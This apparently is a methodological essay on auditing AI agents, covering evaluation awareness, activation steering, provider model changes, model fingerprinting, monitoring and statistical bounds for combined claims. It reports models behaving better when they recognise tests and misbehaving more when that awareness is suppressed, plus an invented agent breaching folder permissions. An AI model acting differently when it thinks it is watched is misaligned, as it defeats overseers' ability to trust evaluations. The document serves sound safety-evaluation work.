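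In the invented audit, the two parts of the claim probably need different corrections. The task requests came from the office's April log, so they should look much like ordinary work. The auditor wrote the permission requests and built a trap into each one. Applying the permission ED of −8 points to the task test would raise the estimated completion rate from 90% to 98%, with no evidence that the agent does any better at work. The auditor should instead rewrite and rerun each test separately.

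### Why an awareness rate is not a correction

Developers now often publish how frequently their models appear to recognise tests. Such a figure is a reason to look for an ED, but it doesn't give the ED's size or direction.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this criticism of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence of awareness is weak or has no connection to what the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness to a specific choice or action. Mythos 5.2 received at least a 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

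This score is more informative than a count of the transcripts in which a model mentions a test, because it concerns the link between awareness and behaviour. But it doesn't show whether awareness made the choice better or worse. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, and finds the card confusing and incomplete on how common awareness is.

An auditor can't tell from the published 43% how much awareness changed the rate of misbehaviour. Suppose the model misbehaved in 5% of the transcripts (an invented figure), and awareness could have changed the outcome only in the 43% with high scores. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in all 43%, the rate without it would be 48%. If awareness caused all of the misbehaviour, perhaps because the model saw no real consequences, the rate without it would be 0%. The true effect is probably much smaller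 than these extremes, since many of the affected choices may have had nothing to do with misbehaviour.

A model can also be highly aware of being tested without its behaviour changing much. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports that the model stated this awareness far more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. If that is right, Sonnet 5's test results need less correction than its awareness rate would suggest.

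Stated awareness may be a poor guide to behaviour even within a single dataset. In the forum post *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, which analyses about 32,000 runs from six models, the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than awareness stated in the written reasoning did. The results are correlational, and no single added phrase had a clear effect after correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, they support directly measuring behaviour under different framings instead of counting the transcripts that mention a test.

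The problem becomes worse when awareness and behaviour are measured in different transcripts. Anthropic looked for signs that a model recognised it was being tested, using Natural Language Autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activations into text. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found these signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive coding and in under 1% of real conversations. The published results didn't pair recognition with behaviour under matching real conditions, so Vishwarupe and colleagues class the SWE-bench success rate as undetermined and the claim about destructive actions as a candidate for inversion.

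An invented example with the office agent shows why the pairing matters. The auditor finds permission breaches in 20 of 200 runs, then finds internal recognition of the test in 40% of a separate batch. If the same share applied to the original batch, the agent recognised the test in 80 runs and not in the other 120. The 20 breaches could be divided between these two groups in any way.

| Possible division of the 20 breaches | Breach rate with recognition | Breach rate without recognition |
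|---|---|---|
| All in runs without recognition | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20 of 120 (17%) |
| In proportion | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| All in runs with recognition | 20 of 80 (25%) | 0 of 120 (0%) |

Choosing the middle row means assuming that awareness has no effect on behaviour, when the auditor was trying to find out whether it does. The ease of multiplying 40% by 10% doesn't justify that assumption.

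To fill in the table, the auditor has to score recognition and behaviour in the same runs. Suppose this gives 2 breaches in 80 runs with recognition (2.5%) and 18 in 120 runs without it (15%). Recognition is then clearly linked to fewer breaches, but it may not be the cause. The agent may have recognised the clumsiest scenarios most easily, and those may also have contained the weakest temptations. Changing one sign that a scenario is a test, while keeping the temptation the same, would help to separate these explanations, as OpenAI's changes to the stated objective did.

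### Steering against awareness

An auditor can use steering to correct for evaluation awareness. This involves recording the model's activations on test-like prompts and on ordinary ones, finding the average difference, and subtracting that direction while the model takes the test. The prompt stays the same, so the task is equally difficult with and without steering.

According to the system card passage in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic inhibited a direction called "Testing vs. Conversation" in Opus 4.6, which reduced stated awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Its rate of misaligned behaviour with this steering was higher than the ordinary rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but lower than that for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's other awareness directions and random directions had much smaller effects on both measures.

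An earlier experiment on Sonnet 4.5 had a similar outcome. The Longterm Wiki reports that suppressing certain internal features lowered stated awareness from 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

#### What can go wrong

Like a helpful-only variant, the steered model is a different system from the original, even though the auditor hasn't changed any weights. The auditor has subtracted a direction from Opus 4.6's activations, and nobody will use the model that way at work.

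Steering may also damage the model's abilities, as it did in Heidari and colleagues' tests, and this can make the model look either safer or less safe. An agent won't open forbidden folders if it can no longer work, but it may open one by mistake if it has only become careless. Covert behaviour usually takes some skill, so a weaker model might attempt it less often or get caught more often.

A model's activations normally come from the text it has read and written. Subtracting a direction from them can produce a combination that no prompt would produce, especially when the auditor subtracts it strongly and at every step. Misbehaviour in such a state shows what the network can do there, but the model might never reach that state in ordinary use. Realistic prompts have other flaws, but they can't put the model in a state that no prompt would produce.

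An auditor also cannot easily tell what a direction isolates. Test prompts and conversations differ in length, format, subject and the amount of danger they describe, and an average difference between them can include all of these. The features that Anthropic suppressed in Sonnet 4.5 included one for "fake or suspicious content" and one for "rationalism and AI safety". An office agent needs to recognize fakes to deal with fraudulent emails. If the auditor suppressed that ability, the agent might open the finance folder because a forged message from a manager had convinced it. The auditor would have made the agent gullible without learning how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

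Removing all evaluation awareness may go too far. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models doing real work sometimes stated that they were being evaluated, in as many as 23.5% of cases for one model, according to Infobae. The auditor wants to know how the agent behaves at work, including when it wrongly suspects a test, and a model steered until it never suspects one would differ from the model the company uses.

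#### Why steered tests are still worth running

Despite these problems, steering can address a model's unstated recognition that it is being tested, which no check of the transcripts can do. It also doesn't require a scenario that a very capable model will accept as real. Such scenarios will become harder to build as models get better at spotting artificial details, and the contributor who quotes Anthropic's results thinks steering may become necessary for testing the alignment of all future models.

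The random controls partly answer the objection about damage. If any disturbance of similar size made Opus 4.6 misbehave, the random directions should have had a similar effect, and they didn't. This suggests that the "Testing vs. Conversation" direction contains something relevant to misaligned behaviour. It doesn't prove that this is awareness, since a direction that lowered the model's caution would also have a larger effect than a random one.

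*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also steered models both towards and away from awareness, while tracking how well they performed. Steering both ways is useful because damage from steering should hurt performance in either direction, whereas a real effect of awareness should usually push behaviour in opposite directions as awareness increases and decreases. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, which describes the same research, reports that the effect differs between models. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the experiment on each new snapshot.

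A rise in misbehaviour under steering shows that the model's weights can produce the behaviour when steered. Its main use is to give the auditor a reason to search for a realistic prompt that produces the behaviour without steering. Finding no change is weaker evidence, but it still helps if stated awareness fell almost to zero and the model's abilities stayed intact. If stated awareness remained at 40%, as in some of the Sonnet 4.5 runs, the model could still have recognised many of the tests.

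For the invented office agent, the auditor runs 1,000 copies in each condition. Steering away from awareness raises the breach rate from 10% to 17%, while steering in random directions at the same strength raises it to 11%. Task completion under the awareness steering falls from 90% to 84%, so some of the additional breaches may be mistakes by a less capable agent. The auditor reads the transcripts of the breaches and separates runs in which the agent opened the wrong folder by accident from runs in which it noted the restriction and opened the folder anyway.

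The realistic runs without steering gave a breach rate of 18%, close to the 17% with steering. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it more likely that the original 10% was too low. The auditor should use the 18% as the estimate for the company's agent, because it comes from the unaltered snapshot, and report the 17% as supporting evidence. If the realistic runs had stayed at 10%, the auditor would have to consider that the agent had recognised these runs as tests too, or that the steering had caused the additional breaches.

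## Handling systems that change during or after the test

In the invented office audit, the 18% breach rate from the realistic runs applies to the company's agent only while the agent matches the May snapshot. Some systems change while answering a single request, and others change between weeks of testing or after the audit ends.

### Four kinds of change

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of modifying a trained model. It treats what changes and how long the change lasts as separate properties. An auditor needs to know both, because a change to the weights can disappear after one answer and a change to a stored prompt can last for months.

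| What changes | How long it lasts | Do two parts tested at different moments concern one system? | What to record or freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount of computation, with fixed weights | One answer | Yes, if both tests used the same settings | Reasoning setting, token limit, number of attempts, rule for choosing an answer |
| The weights, which the system resets after each input | One input | Yes, if the system includes its adaptation procedure | Starting weights, the procedure and the data it uses |
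| Weights or memory that carry over | Until someone resets them | Only if both tests start from the same saved state | A copy of the weights and memory before each test |
| The model or its settings, when the provider changes them | Until the provider's next change | Not without evidence that the provider changed nothing | Exact model name requested and returned, dates, provider's notices |

A model with fixed weights can use more computation by reasoning longer, or by producing several answers and returning the best one. Suppose the office agent gets ten attempts at each ordinary task but one at each permission request. The conjunctive claim would then combine the success rate of an agent with ten attempts with the breach rate of an agent with one, although the weights are identical. Ten attempts would also give the agent more chances to open a forbidden folder. The auditor should therefore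 run both tests with the settings the company will use.

Some systems adjust their weights slightly for each input, answer with the adjusted weights and then discard them. Both tests start from the same snapshot, but the snapshot alone doesn't determine how the system behaves. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that adaptation at test time can weaken safety behaviour learned in training. A permission result from runs without adaptation therefore can't replace one from runs with it. A run-level claim also needs both scores from the same run, because a tempting request may change the weights differently from an ordinary one.

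When weights or notes carry over, the auditor can restore the same saved state before each test, but the result applies only to an agent with that much history. The four-group order test measures the effect of only one earlier session. For an agent that will run for months, the auditor could save its state after a day, a month and three months of work, then run both tests from each saved state.

The effort put into a change is a poor guide to its effect. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI use a threshold of one third of the original training computation when assessing modifications. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg, who object that this threshold may overlook changes that take little computation but alter behaviour substantially, such as steering or edits to a model's stored knowledge.

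Changes by the provider are the hardest to handle, because the auditor can't prevent them and may not hear about them.

### A fairness audit repeated over 13 months

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit result lasts when a company rents its model from a provider. Language models read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied, giving 216 profiles. Each model evaluated every profile 25 times.

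Facchini ran the audit on four models in September 2025 and on six in September 2026. Five weeks later, six models judged the original pitch and five new ones, which brought the total to 248,400 calls. The main measure was how much more the models invested in founders from elite universities, such as Harvard, than in founders from universities such as the University of Utah. The table gives this as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

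| Model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, same name throughout | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then 3.7 Flash, then 3.8 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, then V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large 2411, then 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Of the four models from 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had removed DeepSeek's from the service that Facchini used.

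GPT-4.1's answers had changed too. A joint test of nine effects, including those of gender and origin, found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005), although no single effect was significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. The premium for French names fell from 0.30 to zero. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so they can't explain the change. But the 2025 records don't show which model answered, and Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced the model.

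Some of the change may also be ordinary variation between runs. Claude Fable 5.1 changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year, and GPT-5.6 Sol's premium rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. GPT-4.1 barely changed in its five-week repeat, so chance is a less convincing explanation for its change over the year. But Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, and chose the hypotheses about change over the year after collecting those data. Whatever caused the change, an auditor should check a figure from one date again on another.

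The successor to DeepSeek V3.1 shows what can happen when the parts of a claim come from different versions.

| | Gap in the share of founders funded | Gap in the amount among funded founders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, September 2025 | 7 points | €30,435 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, September 2026 | 33 points | €9,403 |

The newer model favoured elite founders mainly by funding them more often, while the older one gave them more money. An auditor who took the funding decision from the 2025 test and the amount from the 2026 test would report the smaller gap for each, 7 points and €9,403. Both figures would be correct, but neither model had both gaps.

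#### When the audit expires

Facchini considers an audit result valid as long as it describes what the audited model name returns. The provider can change what the name returns at any time, so a fixed term, such as the year that New York City allows for audits of hiring tools, offers little assurance. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the provider announces a model's retirement, redirects a name to another model, or returns a different fingerprint (a code that identifies how it is serving the model).

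Providers' notices are a weak basis for this rule. In the documents Facchini examined, promised notice periods ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice for generally available models but gave three months' notice for a model in the study. When Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, it disclosed this in a changelog, but the responses did not indicate the change.

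The rule also misses unannounced changes. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose while the model name returned with each response stayed the same, so an auditor should also repeat part of each test on a schedule. For the office agent, repeating the 200 permission requests every month would usually reveal a rise in the breach rate from 10% to 20% but would probably miss a rise to 12%.

Facchini also proposes auditing a whole class of models, because the elite premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch and statistically supported in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. This is good evidence that the next model will favour elite founders too. It doesn't help with claims about size, such as a breach rate of at most 15%, because the size of the premium varied widely between models and pitches.

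### Identifying a model from one-word answers

An auditor who can reach a model only by name needs a way to check that both tests reached the same model. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, does this with requests such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet". Most models give similar answers, but each also has unusual answers that it tends to repeat. For example, when asked to name a smell, one model may repeatedly answer "petrichor" while most others answer "lavender".

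Parikh built a profile for each of 94 models by counting its answers to up to 96 questions, each asked eight times. To identify an unknown model, the method gives every candidate m the score

Σ log [ (n_m(c, a) + 0.1) / (N_m(c) + 0.1 · V_c) ],

where the sum runs over the unknown model's answers. Here n_m(c, a) is how often candidate m gave answer a to question c in its profile, N_m(c) is its total number of answers to that question, and V_c is the number of different answers from all models plus one. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely match. Adding 0.1 prevents a single new answer from ruling a candidate out.

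With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. It also identified all ten models in a blind test on another host.

Parikh then checked 96 endpoints, the addresses through which different providers offered 13 open-weight models on the marketplace OpenRouter. The method identified 92 as the model they claimed to be. The other four had different explanations:

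| Claimed model | Closest match | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | The provider was serving Gemma 4 under the wrong name |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | The provider had probably turned reasoning off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603, a later release | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Unresolved |

There is strong evidence that the endpoint was labeled with the wrong model name. Its responses usually identified the model as Gemma 4, and the provider billed three test messages as 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the units into which a model divides text. Those counts match Gemma 4's exactly, while Llama 4 Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving the official Llama release but didn't address the token counts.

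With reasoning turned off, other providers' Kimi K2.5 endpoints also looked like Kimi K2, so the method can't distinguish a changed setting from a substitution in this case. Either would be a reason not to combine the two test results.

Calls within a single test can reach two different models. On the day of the check, Parikh sent ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick without choosing a provider, and the bills for four of them matched the endpoint serving Gemma 4. The auditor of the office agent should therefore fix the provider, then ask the identification questions before and after each test. These questions are best put directly to the underlying model, because even a one-line system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since the bill for the entire check of the endpoints was $7.20.

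A mismatch is more informative than a match. Besides the four exceptions, 18 endpoints differed measurably from other providers' versions of the same model, yet the method still identified them as that model. A small update that affects only how the office agent treats forbidden folders might not change its answers about its favourite bird and smell. The method also assigns any model without a profile to its nearest relative, and a dishonest provider could recognise the published questions and send them to the genuine model. Comparing the agent's answers from the two test weeks directly would avoid the need for a profile but would not solve the other problems.

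### Two futures with the same audit record

Identification can show that both tests reached the same model, but not what will happen after the audit. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) illustrate this with a hospital that gives on-call clinicians temporary permission to export records. The audit finds approved requests, completed tasks and no violations. In one future, every permission expires before the next shift. In the other, a separate program keeps renewing some permissions, and a later change sends more records from a rare group through the sessions that use them. The audit record is the same in both futures because it contains nothing about the renewal program.

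Suppose that a decision rule reads this record and approves the system with probability p, rejects it with probability q and abstains with probability r. It receives the same record in both futures, so these probabilities are the same in both. Approval is wrong in the harmful future, and rejection is wrong in the safe one. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of the two error probabilities must be at least half of that sum:

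max(p, q) ≥ (1 − r) / 2.

A rule that abstains in 20% of cases must therefore be wrong in at least 40% of cases in one of the two futures. No other analysis of the same record can lower this limit.

The theorem gives the error in the worse of the two futures, not the average over both. If harmful futures are rare, a rule that always approves will usually be right, but wrong whenever a harmful one occurs. Estimating how rare they are requires evidence from outside the record. Behera and Payal present the theorem as an application of standard statistical ideas and don't estimate how often such pairs of futures arise in practice.

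#### What fresh monitoring recovered

The benchmark contains 272 simulated pairs of a safe and a harmful future, covering access permissions, scheduling and shared servers. The two futures in each pair run for 50 rounds of updates and have identical audit records. Nine decision rules, from always rejecting to more elaborate statistical procedures, made the same decisions in both futures of every pair. The theorem guarantees this result, so the result mainly confirms that no information about the future leaked into the records.

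The more useful experiment added fresh observations from after the update. A monitor counted harmful outcomes in each affected group and calculated an interval around the observed rate. After n observations in a group, the interval extends on each side by

h = √( ln(2G · n(n + 1) / α) / 2n ),

where G is the number of groups and α is the total chance of error allowed, here 5%. The monitor approved the system if the whole interval was at or below 15% harm for every group, and rejected it if the whole interval was above 15% for any group. Otherwise, it returned "cannot determine".

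After 1,000 observations, the monitor had rejected 63% of the harmful systems but approved none of the safe ones. By 5,000, it had classified all 272 pairs correctly. A harder experiment varied how far the harm rate was from 15%, how rare the affected group was and how many outcomes were missing. Within 20,000 observations, the monitor met the standard for reliable decisions in only 4 of the 18 settings. A less conservative method that also permits repeated checks met it in 9, so the monitor's conservative formula caused part of the delay.

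The formula implies that the monitor would need about 12,500 requests with a forbidden folder to establish that the office agent's breach rate is too high, if the true rate is 18% and the limit is 15%. Ordinary office work might take years to supply that many. A single planned test could establish the same thing with 1,000 runs. The monitor needs more because its bound allows for a check after every request and assumes little about the data.

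The monitor also assumes that each group's harm rate stays constant. If the provider replaces the model halfway through, observations from before and after the change measure different rates. The auditor should restart the count after a known replacement and use the identification questions to look for unannounced ones. Because all of the benchmark's data are synthetic, its observation counts can indicate what makes monitoring difficult, but they don't predict how many observations real offices would need.

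### When the tested system is gone

Monitoring a successor can show whether the successor is safe, but it can't complete the audit of the model that the successor replaced. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) distinguish the record of a decision from the system that made it and from how that system would have responded to other inputs. A good record can preserve the decision and its basis, but once nobody can run the system, the record can't show how the system would have responded to inputs that nobody tried.

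With a complete set of transcripts from the office agent, someone could still recount the breaches or look for signs of evaluation awareness. They could not learn how the agent would have treated a differently named folder, or whether its breach rate would have fallen without the leftover notes. If the auditor had tested only tasks before the model became unavailable, nobody could test permissions later. If the auditor had tested both properties separately, the two rates would still be available, but nobody could rerun the agent to find out how often both properties held in the same run.

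A model can be retired long before its audit report goes out of use. In a census of 22 model retirements at three providers, the median time from release to retirement was about 16 months. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years, but it doesn't require them to keep the model available for that long. Retirement doesn't necessarily mean that the provider has destroyed the weights. The same model may remain available on another company's platform, although serving it there could change the test condition.

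Tests of a recommended replacement can't show how the old model behaves. Siddiqui had several models make the same 50 approve-or-decline decisions. Ku and Siddiqui later used those results to compare Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommended as its replacement. The newer model reversed 19 of the 50 decisions, 18 of them from approval to refusal.

They chose this comparison after the data existed, and the two models ran with different output limits and reasoning settings, so the 38% doesn't isolate the effect of replacement. But it is much larger than the variation within a single model. When Siddiqui put each case to the same model three times, the decision varied in only about 2% of combinations of model and case.

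Ku and Siddiqui recommend saving the raw responses, instructions, tool settings, exact model version and a list of untested questions. They also recommend running comparisons that may matter later while the model is still available. For the office agent, those would include requests with and without a forbidden folder, and with and without saved notes. Once the provider announces a retirement date, the auditor should prioritize runs that score both properties together.

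A provider may also retire the language model that judged the May transcripts, and the auditor then can't score the June transcripts by exactly the same standard. If the auditor has saved the May transcripts, a new judge can score both sets.

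## Calculating what separate results support together

After tying each rate to a snapshot and a test condition, the auditor can work out what the rates support together. For a run-level claim, the auditor can calculate only a range of possible answers from separate tests.

### From two rates to a joint rate

In the invented audit, the auditor scored each of 200 runs on both properties. The agent completed the task in 80% of them, stayed within its permissions in 90% and did both in 75%. Suppose the auditor had instead tested each property separately on requests of the same kind, and knew only the 80% and 90% rates.

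The agent fails the task in 20% of runs and breaks a permission in 10%. At most 30% of runs therefore go wrong in one way or the other, so at least 70% go right in both. The joint rate also can't exceed 80%, because only completed runs count towards it. For any two rates p and q,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q).

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. The joint rate is 70% if the agent never fails in both ways in the same run, and 80% if every breach happens in a run that fails anyway. Multiplying the two rates gives 72%, which is correct only if the properties are independent, and they weren't independent in the jointly scored runs.

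The range gets wider as parts are added. For d parts with rates q₁ to q_d, the lower limit is max(0, q₁ + … + q_d − (d − 1)) and the upper limit is the smallest rate (Tabri, 2026, *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation*). If ten parts each hold in 90% of runs, all ten could hold together in anywhere from 0% to 90% of runs.

An auditor who splits the results of both tests by the same kinds of request can sometimes narrow the range. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) applies the bounds separately for each value of a background variable, then averages them. Here is how that could work for the office agent if calendar and expense requests each made up half of the total (all figures are invented).

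| Kind of request | Completed | Stayed within permissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 95% | 88% | 83% to 88% |
| Expenses | 65% | 92% | 57% to 65% |
| All | 80% | 90% | 70% to 76.5% |

The upper limit falls because the permissions rate is the smaller of the two on calendar requests, while the completion rate is smaller on expenses. The lower limit would rise only if the two rates for some kind of request added up to less than 100%.

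Tabri shows that partial records can also narrow the range, even if nobody scored any run for both properties and the outcome of a run influenced what people chose to check. For example, a company may know that 80% of all runs complete the work and 90% have clean logs. If staff check the work in half of the runs and find 90% complete, completion in the other half must be 70%. If the security team checks the logs in that other half and finds 96% clean, the staff's half must be 84% clean. Both properties can then hold in at most 84% of the staff's half and 70% of the other half, or 77% of all runs. In Tabri's own example, the upper limit on the share of families who stay in the bottom fifth of incomes for three generations falls from 20% to 11.25%, although no record contains two incomes from the same family. The method requires exact overall rates, which an auditor rarely has, and Tabri leaves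 sampling error to future work.

### Allowing for the test condition and for chance

The range of 70% to 80% applies to the test. If the completion rate at work could differ from the test by up to 5 points and the permission rate by up to 10, the completion rate lies between 75% and 85% and the permission rate between 80% and 100%. The lower limit on the joint rate becomes 75% + 80% − 100% = 55%, and the upper limit becomes 85%.

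The auditor also has to allow for chance, since each rate comes from only 200 runs. With two 95% intervals, the probability that both contain the true rates is only guaranteed to be at least 90%, because the chances of error can add up. Using 97.5% intervals raises that guarantee to 95%. These intervals extend about 6.3 points either side of the completion rate and 4.8 points either side of the permission rate.

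| What the auditor allows for | Joint rate |
|---|---|
| Unknown relation between the two properties | 70% to 80% |
| The same, plus shifts of up to 5 and 10 points | 55% to 85% |
| The same, plus sampling error | 44% to 91% |

The limits of 5 and 10 points need evidence, and bridging tests are the best source of it. When the auditor made the permission requests more realistic, the breach rate rose by 8 points, with an interval of about 1 to 15. A limit of 10 points covers the estimate but not the whole interval. With a limit of 15, the lower end of the second row would fall from 55% to 50%. The effects found by two bridging tests on different disturbances may not simply add. More realistic permission requests worsened the agent's result by 8 points, and one earlier office task worsened it by 12, but nobody has measured both together. The combined effect could be 20 points, less if the same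 runs account for both effects, or more if each effect makes the other worse.

If no bridging test exists for permissions, the permission rate at work could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the joint rate anything from 0% to 85%. If none exists for tasks either, the joint rate could also be anything from 0% to 100%. An expert can supply limits instead, but the result then depends on the expert's judgement, which a larger test will not improve.

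Economists call this kind of problem partial identification, in which the data narrow a quantity to a range and more data of the same kind can't narrow it further. It also affects scoring. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider estimating how common a property is, such as toxicity in comments, from only the yes-or-no answers of language models. Without outside evidence of how often the models are right, the answers are compatible with every share from 0% to 100%. The models might say yes equally often to toxic and harmless comments, which would make their answers uninformative. Assuming that they say yes at least as often to the toxic ones doesn't help, because the rates could still be equal. Chen and colleagues prove that if a method always gives an interval, and that interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time in all such cases,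 then the method must return the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time when the answers are uninformative, at any sample size.

Checking a scorer against known cases gives it the information it lacks. Suppose that a judge model, and not the access log, had flagged breaches in 10% of the office agent's runs. People then check other transcripts by hand and establish that the judge catches at least 80% of real breaches and clears at least 95% of clean runs. With w for the share flagged, a for the first of those minimum rates and b for the second, the true breach rate θ satisfies

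(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a,

which gives 5.3% to 12.5%. Asking the same judge ten times would not replace the hand checks, since it may repeat its mistakes. Several different models may share mistakes as well, because they learn from overlapping data. In one application to toxicity labels, Chen and colleagues roughly halved the width of the range by checking three models individually instead of only counting their votes.

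### Ten intervals and one decision

A system-level claim means only that each rate meets its own standard, so the auditor can avoid the Fréchet bounds. But there seems to be a conflict in how the errors add up.

An auditor who calculates ten 95% intervals can guarantee only a 50% chance that all ten contain the true values, because the ten 5% chances of error may add up to 50%. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To guarantee 95% for the whole set, the auditor needs 99.5% intervals, which are about 43% wider.

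Suppose the auditor runs a separate test for each of ten standards, and a system below any given standard would pass that standard's test at most 5% of the time. If the auditor announces "all ten standards are met" only when the system passes every test, a rule called the intersection-union test, the auditor will wrongly make this announcement at most 5% of the time, with no adjustment for the number of tests.

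The proof is short. If the announcement is false, the system misses at least one standard; call it standard i. The auditor makes the announcement only if the system passes every test, including test i. Therefore

P(pass all ten) ≤ P(pass test i) ≤ 5%.

The proof does not require the tests to be independent, so the auditor can score all ten properties in the same runs. The tests can also have different error rates. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves that the overall error rate is then at most the largest of them.

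Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed the rule for buyers of goods that must meet several standards, and said he hadn't found such a simple test in the literature. His example was upholstery fabric, with nine specifications for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. A buyer can apply the rule without modelling how all nine vary together, which would be very hard to do realistically.

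Both results are correct because the two methods limit the chance of different errors. The ten intervals fail as a set if any one of them misses the true rate. If the office agent's true breach rate is 5% and its interval runs from 6% to 14%, the interval is wrong, but the claim that the rate is at most 15% is still true. The intersection-union test supports a single conclusion, and only if all ten tests support it. An auditor who publishes ten figures for readers to use separately therefore needs the wider intervals, while one who publishes only the decision can use the ordinary tests.

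#### Applying the test to the office agent

Suppose the company wants the agent to complete at least 65% of requests that contain a temptation, and to break a permission in at most 15% of them. With 160 completions and 20 breaches in 200 runs, the one-sided 95% lower limit for completion is about 75%, and the upper limit for breaches is about 14%. The agent passes both tests, so the auditor can assert both parts for the test condition with an error rate of at most 5%. If the claim is about the office, the auditor must first apply the allowed shifts. Completion could then be as low as 70%, which still passes, but breaches could be as high as 24%, so the agent fails the permissions test.

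The audit has to require evidence that the system meets the standard. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Under Berger's rule, the auditor presumes that the product fails at least one requirement. If the auditor presumed compliance instead, the agent could pass because the test was too small. For example, two breaches in ten runs aren't enough to show whether the breach rate is above or below 15%.

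#### What the rule costs

Requiring an agent to pass every test protects users from bad agents but can fail good ones. If an agent meets all ten standards and has a 90% chance of passing each test, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time when the results are independent. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) explains that this rule needs an adjustment for false failures, not for false passes. To guarantee a good agent a 90% chance of passing all ten tests, each test has to pass it 99% of the time, which takes more runs.

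The rule is often stricter than its 5% error rate suggests. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) points out that if two properties both fall short and their tests are independent, both tests will pass by mistake at most 0.25% of the time (0.05²). *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions a proposal to loosen the individual tests for this reason. That would be risky in an audit. Berger shows that the error rate reaches the full 5% when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. A highly capable agent whose breach rate is slightly too high fits that description well.

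If an auditor runs three independent tests for faults, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and reports a fault when any of them finds one, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Making each test stricter solves this, but the auditor can then conclude only that there is a fault somewhere. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) gives an example with tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, where only biology has a small p-value (0.011). The joint test supports the claim that attitudes differ by gender towards at least one subject, but a claim about biology in particular rests on the biology test alone.

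### How probable the whole claim is

The 5% is the rate at which the rule approves substandard systems. The probability that an approved system is substandard is different, because it also depends on how common good systems are. Suppose 20 of 100 systems meet every standard, and the rule approves 16 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. Then 4 of the 20 approved systems, or 20%, are substandard. If only 5 of the 100 met every standard, the rule would approve about 4 of them and about 5 substandard systems.

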